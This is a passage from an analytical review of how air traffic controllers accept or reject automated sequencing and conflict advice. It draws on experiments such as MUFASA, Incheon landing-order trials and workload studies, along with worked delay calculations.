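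It is easy to mistake a sensible decision for this kind of rigidity. Suppose the controller accepts "C first" and slows B from 250 to 158 knots, then realises that the order is wrong and returns B to 250 knots. If the speed changes happen instantly and the two jets still need 1.3 minutes between them, the result depends on when the controller reverses the order:

| Order reversed | B passes at | C passes at | Total delay to B and C |
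|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 7.2 min | 10.1 min | none |
| After 3 minutes | 8.3 min | 10.1 min | 1.1 min |
| After 6 minutes | 9.4 min | 10.7 min | 2.8 min |
| Never | 11.4 min | 10.1 min | 4.2 min |

After three minutes, B has already lost 1.1 minutes that nobody can recover. Keeping the sequence would add another 3.1 minutes of delay, so the controller should reverse the order, however much work went into the current one. After six minutes, reversing it would save only 1.4 minutes and would now mean slowing C as well, so a busy controller could reasonably keep the sequence. An observer who saw only that the controller kept a bad sequence could not tell whether the controller had made a sunk-cost error or correctly judged that it was too late to change.

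Gronlund and colleagues looked for rigidity in the experiment in which five controllers planned faster with a simple ordering tool. To test the effect of detail, they had the planners use the tool in two ways. In one scenario, the planners had to sequence every aircraft in the two main streams and mark how to achieve that sequence, for instance by a change of speed or heading. In another, they could postpone as many of these decisions as they liked.

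The planners marked actions for 94% of the aircraft when they had to make a complete plan, and for about two-thirds when they could choose. On a nine-point scale, the complete plans received an average quality rating of 5.25 and the partial plans 5.55. Gronlund and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction, but it was small and not statistically significant, and they described it as only a hint.

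The experiment also gave rigidity little time to appear. Each scenario ran for ten minutes after the planner finished the initial plan. In an earlier experiment with the same display, differences in plan quality emerged only in the second ten minutes, when planners had to adapt to changing traffic. The quality rating was also an indirect measure of rigidity. It combined the planner's and the colleague's opinions of several aspects of the plan, and did not show whether anyone kept to a sequence they should have changed.

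The study also does not show that controllers follow wrong sequences, because the researchers never gave them a wrong one. The tool worked from each aircraft's current position, heading and speed, so it would have put B ahead of C. The planners treated its order as a first draft. They had as much time as they wanted to adjust it before the traffic started moving, and they could still revise it afterwards.

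If the sunk-cost idea is right, ready-made advice could even be easier to override. The tool saved the planners almost four minutes, so they had put less work into the order than if they had built it by hand. A controller should likewise find it easier to abandon an arrival manager's sequence than their own, at least until they have started giving pilots instructions based on it. To test this, researchers would have to plant the same error in both kinds of plan and record how long controllers took to abandon each.

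## The social explanation: overriding must be justified to others

According to the social explanation, some controllers follow bad advice to avoid having to justify a different order to others. A controller may be sure that the arrival manager is wrong and have a better order ready, but still bring C in first. Changing the order would mean asking other people to change their plans, and perhaps explaining the decision later if it turned out badly.

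In this explanation, controllers who follow wrong advice have checked it and correctly judged it to be wrong, which researchers can't tell from a count of wrong actions. Most of the case for the explanation therefore comes from legal researchers, safety specialists and controllers' organisations arguing about what controllers would do, and very little comes from measurements of controllers' behaviour.

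### The cost of changing a shared sequence

When software suggests a turn to keep one aircraft out of a conflict, the controller can often choose a different turn and tell one pilot. A landing order, by contrast, covers flights that several controllers are handling. En route controllers have already slowed aircraft to meet their assigned times, and the approach and tower controllers expect the aircraft in that order. Under Europe's ATM Master Plan, controllers choose how to achieve the order but take the order itself as given. Under the FAA's metering rules, changing the order requires coordination with the affected sectors.

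In the original example, B and C were the only aircraft using the merging point. In a full queue, the same kind of correction brings less benefit and involves more people. Suppose four jets of the same type, A, B, C and D, must pass the point 1.3 minutes apart, and the tool has the wrong speed for B instead of C and puts B fourth. A, D and C will pass at 7.5, 8.8 and 10.1 minutes, and none of them can arrive earlier. The tool schedules B for 11.4 minutes, although it could pass at 7.2.

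| New place for B | B gains | Other flights lose | Flights delayed | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, ahead of C | 1.3 min | 1.3 min | 1 | none |
| Second, ahead of D and C | 2.6 min | 2.6 min | 2 | none |
| First | 4.2 min | 3.0 min | 3 | 1.2 min |

Moving B up one or two places only shifts the delay to other flights. To save any time overall, the controller has to put B first and delay three other aircraft by a minute each. If those aircraft are in three other sectors, three colleagues have to slow their own traffic for a flight they aren't handling. The four flights together save a net 1.2 minutes. A controller who decides this isn't worth calling three colleagues may well be right.

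The calls can also help, because a colleague may confirm that B is closer or know a good reason for the odd order. The National Research Council counted negotiation among controllers, dispatchers and pilots as a human strength worth preserving.

The experiments described so far don't show whether the need to coordinate prevents more good overrides than bad ones. Strickland's participants worked alone, and Skitka's pairs shared one simulated cockpit. No participant had to persuade a controller in a neighbouring sector who was already following the advice.

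### The asymmetry of blame

A controller who overrides the recommended sequence and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why they departed from a plan that everyone else was following. Following a bad recommendation may cause the same delay, but it doesn't look like a personal choice, because the controller can say that the system recommended it.

Fear of blame should matter most when the controller is unsure, because even a slight difference in blame could then decide the choice. In the earlier example, with a 27% chance that the advice was wrong, the expected delay was 48 seconds from following it and 44 from overriding it. If only a wrong override brings blame, and the controller minds that blame as much as about six more seconds of delay, following becomes the better choice for them personally. If the advice had a 67% chance of being wrong, they would have to mind the blame as much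 as five minutes of delay for following to be the better choice.

Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, similarly predicts that staff who worry about their accountability may be reluctant to use an AI assistant, or may always agree with it when a situation isn't clear-cut. But Kirwan also describes a "double bind", in which people are blamed whether they ignored good advice or followed bad advice. If the blame were equal, it would give controllers no reason to prefer following the advice. The paper is based on three experts applying a safety-culture questionnaire to imagined AI assistants, and doesn't measure how controllers behave.

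### Legal liability

Legal research only partly supports the asymmetry. Contissa (2011), in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, says that liability falls mainly on controllers and pilots, and treats the question of when people may override automatic devices as open. He also argues that people who choose an automated system as a tool for thinking commit themselves to its results, much as an employer answers for an employee, which would make "the system recommended it" a poor defence.

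Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2012), in *Liabilities and automation in aviation*, explain that an individual's civil liability depends on fault, while organisations can sometimes be liable without fault. Criminal liability generally applies only to individuals. A court judging a controller would therefore ask whether they had used proper skill and care. A controller who followed sequencing advice that the radar plainly contradicted might fail that test as easily as one who overrode the advice by mistake.

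Courts can also look beyond the controller. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed the controller's instruction, and the other had followed a conflicting instruction from its collision-avoidance device. A Swiss court convicted several managers of the air traffic control company, partly because they had tolerated a practice of leaving one controller to run two workstations at night. A Spanish court ordered the makers of the device to pay damages because their guide for pilots didn't make clear that its instructions took priority over a controller's. That judgment was under appeal in 2012. But Contissa and colleagues describe the Swiss court's focus on managers as unusual, since most proceedings concentrate on the last person in the chain.

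McAllister (2015) argues that automation may place more of the FAA's actions outside the US law that lets accident victims seek compensation for government negligence. The argument concerns victims' claims against the government, so it is only weak evidence about what an individual controller fears.

All of this work is mainly about accidents, but a bad landing order usually causes a delay of only a few minutes. A controller who rejects a suggested sequence is much more likely to face a supervisor or an annoyed colleague than a judge. Contissa and colleagues list disciplinary liability, which can mean a reprimand or dismissal, but they don't examine how often employers discipline controllers for departing from a sequence.

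### What controllers say about blame

Controllers' own organisations expect the blame to be unequal. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a policy that controllers should not be liable when an automated system's advice on resolving a conflict leads to a loss of required separation. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) proposed shorter wording but kept the principle.

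A year later, IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) considered the reverse case, in which a controller ("ATCO") disregards advice they are convinced is wrong and the aircraft lose separation anyway. IFATCA assumes that the controller would almost certainly be liable, though it cites no court ruling and acknowledges that each state's legal system would decide. A controller who believes this has a reason to follow doubtful advice, whether or not a court would agree.

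Controllers would have a stronger reason to follow advice if a rule protected those who followed it but not those who rejected it. IFATCA also wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool until liability for it is settled.

According to the same 2025 paper, controllers' feelings or sense of liability would not change even if programmers were held to be the source of an accident. If so, the asymmetry is weaker, because controllers can't expect following the system to spare them from feeling responsible, even when it protects them legally.

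### Just culture

In theory, aviation already protects controllers who make an honest mistake, whether by following the tool or overriding it. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) gives the European Union's definition of "just culture", under which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This rule should protect a controller who put B first for sensible reasons, even if the tool turned out to be right.

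Baumgartner and Malakis, who are both controllers, ask who is to blame if something goes wrong after an AI assistant makes a "peculiar suggestion". They point out that the protection of a just culture depends on training and that controllers receive no formal training in machine learning. It would therefore be hard to blame them for decisions that arise from machine learning. This applies equally to accepting and rejecting the suggestion, so a just culture that worked as intended would remove much of the asymmetry between the two.

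The protection is weaker outside aviation. Baumgartner, in *Ethics in Air Traffic Control*, says that the concept is almost unknown in national legal systems. *Introduction to Just Culture*, a presentation on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says that people may learn from an event a controller reports if it stays with the organisation or the regulator. If they expect it to go to court, the process becomes about apportioning blame and protecting the individual.

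Kirwan gives an example of what a controller might then leave out: that they considered that the AI might be right but preferred their own experience. Admitting this could get them in trouble in court. A controller who followed advice they thought was wrong would have a similar reason to keep quiet, so incident reports are a poor way to count such cases. And if nobody reports the order that the old speed in C's record produced, nobody corrects that speed.

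### Experiments on accountability

If fear of having to explain themselves makes controllers follow bad advice, more accountability should make the problem worse. Experiments have mostly found that accountability helps or makes no difference.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked a moving target. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response times or tracking did not have the same benefit.

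The effect depends on what people are accountable for. A controller whose supervisor asks only whether flights met their assigned times has little reason to question the schedule, but would have a reason to check it if the supervisor asked whether the sequence made sense. This is an inference from an experiment with students at a simulator, which did not involve landing orders.

The evidence on professional pilots is less clear. In the 1998 experiment with the false engine fire, Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check more, because conscientious people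 may do both.

Professionals may also already behave as if somebody will review their work. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes research in which holding salespeople accountable somewhat reduced how much they distorted information while making a decision. Accountability did not reduce distortion in auditors, who had distorted less to begin with. Controllers may be more like the auditors.

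Evidence from other tasks is limited. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability with automation, and in both the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but not significantly in how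 prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the differences.

Accountability could help in a laboratory and still discourage overrides at work, and the difference may lie in the audience. Wilkins describes a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their views to someone with a different position either thought about those views in a more complex way or changed them. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before deciding and don't know their audience's views. A controller usually knows who will ask about an override, either the traffic manager who owns the schedule or a colleague whose flight lost a minute. Expecting that conversation could make the controller check the order more carefully but also be less willing to change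 it.

These experiments don't test that possibility, because they counted errors without separating people who missed the contradiction from people who noticed it and followed the advice anyway. Only the second group would support the social explanation.

### The software as an authority

Some people may obey a machine because they think it has the right to decide, which is different from trusting its accuracy. A controller who follows the arrival manager's advice despite thinking it is wrong is treating the software like a superior.

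Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors in the 2000 experiment partly to a belief that automated aids have superior judgement. That is evidence that people trusted the aid's accuracy, but not that anyone obeyed an aid they thought was wrong. Skitka also found no general preference for the computer in written scenarios.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) offers an explanation closer to obedience. Writing mainly about military systems, Cummings argues that computers can weaken users' sense of responsibility, especially when users see the interface as a legitimate authority. The system may then act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. The paper presents a design argument, not an experiment, and delaying a passenger jet by four minutes is very different from firing a weapon.

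In air traffic control, a recommendation often has human authority behind it, such as that of the local managers who decide on SMART's advice. A controller who obeys a metering time they believe is wrong may be deferring to the people and rules behind it. By contrast, the ALIAS Consortium's *Final Project Report*, from a European project on liability that ended in 2013, warns that automation may give staff "inputs they may not be in a position to question". A controller who can't find out why C is first can tell a traffic manager little more than that the order looks odd.

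The controller could still say that the sequence looks wrong. Kirwan discusses research on "safety citizenship", which includes willingness to speak up about safety. He lists unclear roles, job insecurity and conflicts with colleagues among the things that can weaken it. He suggests that AI could affect all of these, but doesn't measure whether it makes controllers speak up less. If controllers come to see safety as the software's job, they might say nothing about a bad sequence even when they don't fear blame and have no calls to make.

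## The opposing view: controllers reject advice too readily

The five explanations all concern controllers who follow bad advice, but people who design tools for air traffic control have often met controllers who won't use the tools at all. Westin writes in *Strategic Conformance* (2017) that several attempts to introduce software for solving conflicts failed because controllers did not accept it. Svensson and Peukert warn in *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control* that controllers' resistance to automation may lead to disuse.

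On this view, experienced controllers have habits that work, so advice that departs from those habits looks wrong. But the software is most useful when it departs from habit, because it can account for more aircraft and project further ahead. A controller who judges advice by its familiarity will reject the recommendations that would have helped most. Nobody investigates these rejections, because the traffic stays safe and the only loss is a landing slot that nobody knew was available.

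### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The best evidence for this view comes from MUFASA, a European research project that tested whether controllers would take advice from software that solved problems exactly as they did. Westin calls this match between the advice and a controller's own way of working "strategic conformance".

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en route positions, three were finishing their en route training and one worked in a tower. They had 2.5 years of experience on average.

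In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios that ran at four times normal speed. Each scenario contained one conflict that the researchers had designed. All the aircraft flew at the same height, so controllers could change only heading and speed. A ring around the selected aircraft showed which headings were safe.

In the fourth week, the same controllers faced the same conflicts, now with recommendations presented as coming from software. Half were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation.

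| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The differences in acceptance and average response time were statistically significant. Overall, the controllers rejected about a third of the advice, including 64 of the 256 recommendations that replayed their own solutions. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 of 256, or 23.8%.) They accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones.

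The controllers rejected one in three pieces of advice, even though all of it would have solved the conflict and the researchers had told them so. But the researchers had also said that the advice might not be the best available, and had encouraged controllers to find solutions they preferred. Most conflicts have several good solutions, so a controller who swaps one safe turn for another hasn't made a mistake. To show that controllers reject advice too readily, the researchers would need evidence that the controllers' own solutions were worse, and the results don't cover that.

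The response times don't suggest that controllers reject automated advice by reflex either. Controllers took an average of 6.9 seconds to reject advice and 4.7 seconds to accept it. Someone who objected to automation on principle could have rejected the advice immediately.

### Changing one's mind or distrusting the machine

Controllers may have rejected their own solutions because they had changed their minds since the first week, or because they objected to advice from a machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested both explanations, along with the effect of a different display, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Their participants were five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees.

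To measure consistency, they had all fourteen participants solve the same conflict four times without advice (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015, *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*). Two aircraft approached each other at right angles, at the same speed and the same distance from the crossing point, so neither was the obvious one to move. Only three participants started with the same aircraft every time, and eight started with each aircraft twice. They were more consistent in their general approach, with eleven turning their chosen aircraft the same way, either behind the other one or in front of it, at least three times out of four.

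Even a fairly consistent controller would often disagree with their own earlier choice. Suppose a conflict has two reasonable solutions and a controller picks their favourite 85% of the time. The chance that they choose differently on two occasions is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 25%. This matches the rejection rate in MUFASA, so inconsistency could produce that rate without any distrust.

The same calculation is a problem for the opposing view. If controllers accepted only what they would have chosen at that moment, they would have accepted a colleague's contrasting solution about 25% of the time, but they accepted it 56.6% of the time. So they must have accepted much advice that they would not have chosen themselves.

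It is also unclear how many of the rejected solutions were the controllers' own. According to Westin and colleagues, the matching advice in the original experiment included both exact copies and averages of a controller's repeated solutions. A controller who rejected an average may have rejected a solution they had never used.

The test of distrust involved only the five experienced controllers. The researchers told them that some advice came from another controller and some from automation, although all of it came from the same set of recorded solutions. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and closer to their own style. With only one rejection, however, the experiment could not show whether the label affected their decisions.

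Two participants agreed afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One wrote that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. This was reasonable, since the participants knew every suggestion was safe, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if controllers rejected advice too readily.

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching recommendations and 12 of 18 that did not match. Changing the display did not affect how many they accepted. Inconsistency is therefore the better-supported explanation for the original rejections, although Westin and colleagues say only that it could have caused them. They measured inconsistency in different people facing a different conflict.

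An earlier pilot experiment is weak evidence that distrust can do harm. Borst, Westin and Hilburn, in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, gave three retired controllers and two engineering students a display that showed safe and unsafe headings but recommended no solutions. The controllers let aircraft get too close in half of the scenarios, and the students never did. The controllers were sceptical of the display, and Borst and colleagues speculate that they relied on their own judgement instead. But the controllers also had a lower-resolution screen, the students already knew the display, and five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

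### Where controllers turn against automation

In 2012, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson proposed that every automated tool has a "tipping point", beyond which controllers' acceptance drops quickly. Bekier's doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, places that point where the software takes the decision away from the controller. Trust and job satisfaction, the usual predictors of acceptance, explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation. People who weren't controllers had the same tipping point, so it doesn't seem to be specific to the profession.

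An arrival manager that recommends an order and leaves the choice to the controller should fall on the acceptable side of that line. One that assigns times controllers must meet within a minute comes much closer to crossing it. But Bekier measured whether controllers were willing to have a kind of automation, not whether they would accept a particular recommendation. A controller may argue against a new tool for months and then follow it every day once it is installed.

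Controllers may reject even good sequencing advice because they enjoy working out the sequence themselves. *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, 2011) reports on interviews with twenty controllers at a central European provider. The controllers found radar work, including solving conflicts, most motivating, and their most common complaint was having no traffic. All twenty said that automation could not do the core tasks better than people, though Bekier and colleagues concede that the question was leading.

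Experience with automation may not reduce the reluctance to accept it. *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* describes an experiment in which forty people trained on a computer-based air traffic control programme and worked with and without automated help. After working with automated help, they were less willing to accept high levels of automation.

### A landing order that people had to follow

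Whereas MUFASA's advice concerned pairs of aircraft, a Korean simulation tested advice about the landing order. In *The Effect of Advice Information for Arriving Aircraft Landing Order*, Kim, Chai and colleagues (2018) had eighteen people guide six arrivals towards Incheon airport, near Seoul, while departing aircraft flew their routes automatically. Twelve of the participants had completed a controller training course and six had not.

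Each participant worked through five scenarios. In two, picked at random for each person, participants had to follow a landing order supplied by the researchers. It was the order in which the real flights had landed, so Kim and colleagues considered it efficient. They measured the time from the first aircraft's appearance until the last one passed the fix where its approach began.

| | Own order | Supplied order |
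|---|---|---|
| With controller training | 22 min 17 s | 23 min 20 s |
| Without controller training | 24 min 41 s | 23 min 20 s |

The supplied order slowed the trained participants by just over a minute and saved the untrained ones 1 minute 21 seconds. The evidence for a difference between the groups was weak (p = .098), and Kim and colleagues called it significant only because they used a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

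Kim and colleagues attribute the slowdown to advice that ignored what the trained participants intended to do. They base this on interviews in which those participants said that the traffic was light enough to manage alone, and that a sequence different from their own felt like an extra burden. The participants expected such advice to be more useful in heavy traffic, and said they would consult a real tool but not always follow it.

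The experiment measured how much following the order hurt participants' performance. They could not reject it, so the result does not show that experts resist help, though people often cite results like this as evidence that they do. On average, the trained group did better with their own plans than with a sequence that real controllers had used, so they would apparently have been right to override it if they could.

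Some participants repeated the same scenarios about a month later and chose the same landing order only 25% of the time. A tool that copied a person's earlier sequence would have conflicted with their new one the other 75% of the time. This inconsistency makes it hard to treat rejecting a sequence one previously chose as a sign of distrust.

### Knowing where a tool is weak

Working controllers routinely reject some of their tools' output. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and interviewed twelve controllers. One controller recalled a tool that flagged many possible conflicts whenever an aircraft needed to climb. At least half were not real conflicts, and the controller had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but had learned to be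 careful in situations where they had been caught out before.

Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours". A controller may trust a tool for aircraft in level flight but doubt it for climbing ones, and adjusts those boundaries with experience. Colleagues on the same shift also share what they have learned. Procter and Rouncefield argue that this lets controllers work safely with tools that are far from perfect.

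In these accounts, a controller who discards half of a tool's alerts is exercising skill, though the same behaviour might look like prejudice in a log of accepted and ignored warnings. Westin describes similar evidence from Wickens and colleagues, who found that controllers kept using a conflict aid that gave 45% false alarms and stayed safe by checking its alerts against the raw data.

The UK study relies on observation and on what controllers said about their own work, so it can't show how often they dismissed a real alert. The examples it quotes also involve tools that often give false alerts. Controllers quickly learn which alerts keep turning out to be false, but they have far fewer chances to learn the weakness of an arrival manager that uses an old speed once in several months.

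### Cadets and the general public

If working controllers learn when to doubt a tool, professional training might protect people against bad advice in general. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all with some university education and aged 25 or under. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

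In the easier trials, where participants could check the AI's advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The adjusted rates, which cover only trials with wrong advice, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

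That fits the idea that training helps, but the comparison can't isolate training, because West Point selects its students and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The public also had more reason to take advice, since they averaged 52% in the practice trials, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets averaged 77%. Experience did not protect the pilots in the engine-fire study.

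Both cadets and the public apparently rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They call this "algorithm aversion" and count anyone who did not switch to the correct advice. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

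A further doubt is whether the analysis covered only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, as Kahn and colleagues say. Each person had five easier trials, and the AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so the public should have had about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the analysis includes 516. The analysis therefore seems to include nearly every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. If so, a participant who was right from the start, received AI advice that agreed, and kept the same answer was counted as averse to algorithms, and the 45% figure is not evidence that people reject good advice too often.

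### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

MUFASA remains the strongest evidence that working controllers reject sound advice. It can't show that they would reject unsound advice, because the researchers never gave them any. Controllers have to check advice against the positions and speeds on the radar to find out that it is wrong. They can skip that check and still be strict about rejecting advice that clashes with their style, because that only requires comparing it with their habits.

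Suppose a controller likes to land the aircraft on the straighter route first, and C is on the straighter route. When the arrival manager wrongly puts C ahead of B, the order looks familiar and the controller accepts it. An hour later, the tool correctly recommends landing a large jet ahead of a heavy one to save 46 seconds. This breaks the controller's usual pattern, so they reject it. In both cases the controller judged the advice by whether it matched their habits, which made them too trusting the first time and too sceptical the second.

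Suppose half of a tool's advice matches the controller's style, and the controller accepts advice at the MUFASA rates, 75.0% when it matches and 56.6% when it doesn't, whether or not it is right. They will accept about 66% of all advice. If 20 of 1,000 advisories are wrong, they will reject about 335 good ones and follow about 13 bad ones. Real controllers would presumably catch more errors than this. Even so, frequent rejection protects against errors only if controllers reject the advice that is wrong.

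Two other controllers could have the same acceptance rate:

| | Good advice rejected | Bad advice rejected | Bad advice followed | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only by style | 335 | 7 | 13 | 65.8% |
| Catches every error | 322 | 20 | 0 | 65.8% |
| Catches no errors | 342 | 0 | 20 | 65.8% |

When errors are this rare, catching all of them instead of none changes the acceptance rate by only two percentage points, if everything else stays the same. Airport staff could easily mistake that for an effect of weather or traffic. A manager who saw acceptance rise from 66% to 90% would not know whether controllers had stopped rejecting good advice or had stopped checking the advice.

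Designers could increase acceptance by matching the advice to each controller's style, as MUFASA suggests. Westin warns that such personalised systems can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. Controllers might then find a wrong sequence hardest to catch when it looks like their own work.

To tell good judgement from distrust, researchers would need to mix wrong advice with right advice, present both in familiar and unfamiliar styles, and record what each controller would have done without the advice. Controllers who are using good judgement should reject mostly the wrong advice, whatever its style. Controllers who distrust the machine should also reject sound advice, and reject less of it when they think it came from a colleague.

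## Whether workload makes controllers accept doubtful advice

Controllers in the MUFASA experiment accepted more of the advice in busy scenarios than in quiet ones. All of the advice was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. But if busy controllers are just as ready to accept wrong advice, they will accept bad landing orders mostly during a rush, when each one delays the most aircraft.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person in the time available. More traffic usually raises it, though six converging arrivals can be harder to handle than twelve well-spaced ones.

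### What should change as traffic rises

The attention explanation is that busy controllers look less often at the information that could contradict the advice. This would match the engine-gauge experiments, in which people missed far more failures when they had other tasks. If the same thing happens with landing sequences, the errors should come from controllers who never compared B with C.

If the decision explanation is right, busy controllers may look just as often but give the advice more weight. Their gaze records would then look normal, even though they would follow more bad advice.

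The rational explanation predicts that controllers short of time in a rush will first drop the routine comparison, which has little benefit, and keep investigating discrepancies they have already noticed, which has far more. A rush also changes the balance of risks. In the earlier example, it roughly halved the harm of wrongly following the advice relative to that of wrongly overriding it, bringing the ratio close to the point where overriding stops being worthwhile. On those figures, a sensible controller would override doubtful advice on a quiet afternoon and could reasonably go either way at the peak.

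Under the dependence explanation, each extra aircraft makes it harder for controllers to keep their own plan, so busy controllers should notice as many errors as before but correct fewer of them. The social explanation predicts a similar pattern, because changing a full queue affects more colleagues, who are also busy.

Heavy traffic could also make controllers less likely to accept doubtful advice. Reading advice takes time, and a controller who already has a familiar solution may stop consulting the tool. The controller would then avoid the tool's bad advice but also miss its good advice.

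Error counts can't distinguish between the first two explanations, as the simplified race to a threshold of 1 shows. Suppose wrong advice always slows the build-up of evidence for the correct response by 0.2 units per second. Suppose also that a busy controller, who gives these two aircraft only part of their attention, gathers that evidence at 0.65 units per second instead of 0.8.

| | Correct response ready at | Wrong response ready at | Result |
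|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no advice (0.8 and 0.5) | 1.25 s | 2.00 s | Correct |
| Quiet, wrong advice (0.6 and 0.5) | 1.67 s | 2.00 s | Correct |
| Busy, no advice (0.65 and 0.5) | 1.54 s | 2.00 s | Correct |
| Busy, wrong advice (0.45 and 0.5) | 2.22 s | 2.00 s | Wrong |

The advice has the same influence in the second and fourth rows. It causes an error only when the controller is busy, because the evidence against it is weaker then. An experimenter who recorded only the answers could easily conclude, mistakenly, that busy people give advice more weight.

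### Five flights in four minutes

The rerouting experiment by Woroch and colleagues varied both the workload and the quality of the advice. Its sixteen participants, all novices, worked through ten scenarios. In each one, a storm had closed the planned route of five flights, and the participant had four minutes to move them all to other routes. Every flight had six alternatives, and each alternative had a score:

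score = 8.1 × (70 − weather) + 14 × (20 − aircraft in own airspace) + 9 × (20 − aircraft in neighbouring airspace) + 7.4 × (20 − minutes of delay)

A higher weather number meant worse weather. The penalty was therefore 7.4 points for an extra minute of delay and 14 points for an extra aircraft in the participant's own airspace.

The table of routes started almost empty. To see the details of a route, participants had to select it and wait three seconds, a delay that Woroch and colleagues added partly to stop people from inspecting everything. In eight of the ten scenarios, software recommended one or three routes for each flight and showed their details immediately. Its recommendations were good in four of these scenarios and poor in the other four.

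| Routes recommended per flight | Good advice | Poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| One | The best route for four flights, the second best for one | The second best for two flights, the third best for three |
| Three | The best three for four flights, the second to fourth best for one | The second to fourth best for two flights, the third to fifth best for three |

Participants also had two side tasks. They had to report the aircraft count whenever a cell on a grid turned red, and deal with incoming messages. At low workload, each task came up four times during the four minutes, so participants were interrupted every 30 seconds on average. At high workload, each came up ten times, which meant an interruption every 12 seconds on average.

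By a rough estimate, participants had little time to check every route. With one recommendation per flight, five other routes remained to inspect. Viewing all of them for all five flights, at three seconds each, meant 75 seconds of waiting. If each interruption took five seconds and participants didn't deal with it while waiting, they would have had 125 seconds left at low workload to compare routes and choose, or 25 seconds per flight. At high workload they would have had 65 seconds, or 13 per flight.

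High workload and poor advice each lowered participants' scores, and poor advice lowered them more when workload was high (interaction F(1,14) = 7.24, p = .018). Woroch and colleagues explain that participants with time to spare could examine the alternatives and make up for a poor recommendation, while busy ones had to rely on it.

Poor advice in this experiment was still fairly good. A single poor recommendation was the second or third best route of six, and the researchers had told participants that the weather on every open route was safe to fly through. Accepting it meant taking a worse route, which is very different from obeying dangerous advice. Delaying B to let C through is closer to taking a worse route, since it wastes time but keeps the jets apart.

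The experiment also differs from the B and C case in that Woroch's participants could not see that a better route existed until they had selected it and waited. The radar shows both jets all the time, so a controller can find the contradiction at a glance, or at least start to. The experiment therefore tests whether busy people look for evidence, but provides little information about what they do with evidence in front of them.

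### Whether busy participants followed the tool more

The interaction could have appeared even if participants accepted no more bad advice when they were busy, although it seems to show that they did. Suppose they followed good advice 80% of the time and poor advice 40% of the time, whatever their workload. Suppose also that the best route was worth 100 points and the poor recommendation 85, and that participants who chose for themselves found routes worth 95 points on average when they had time and 85 when they were busy.

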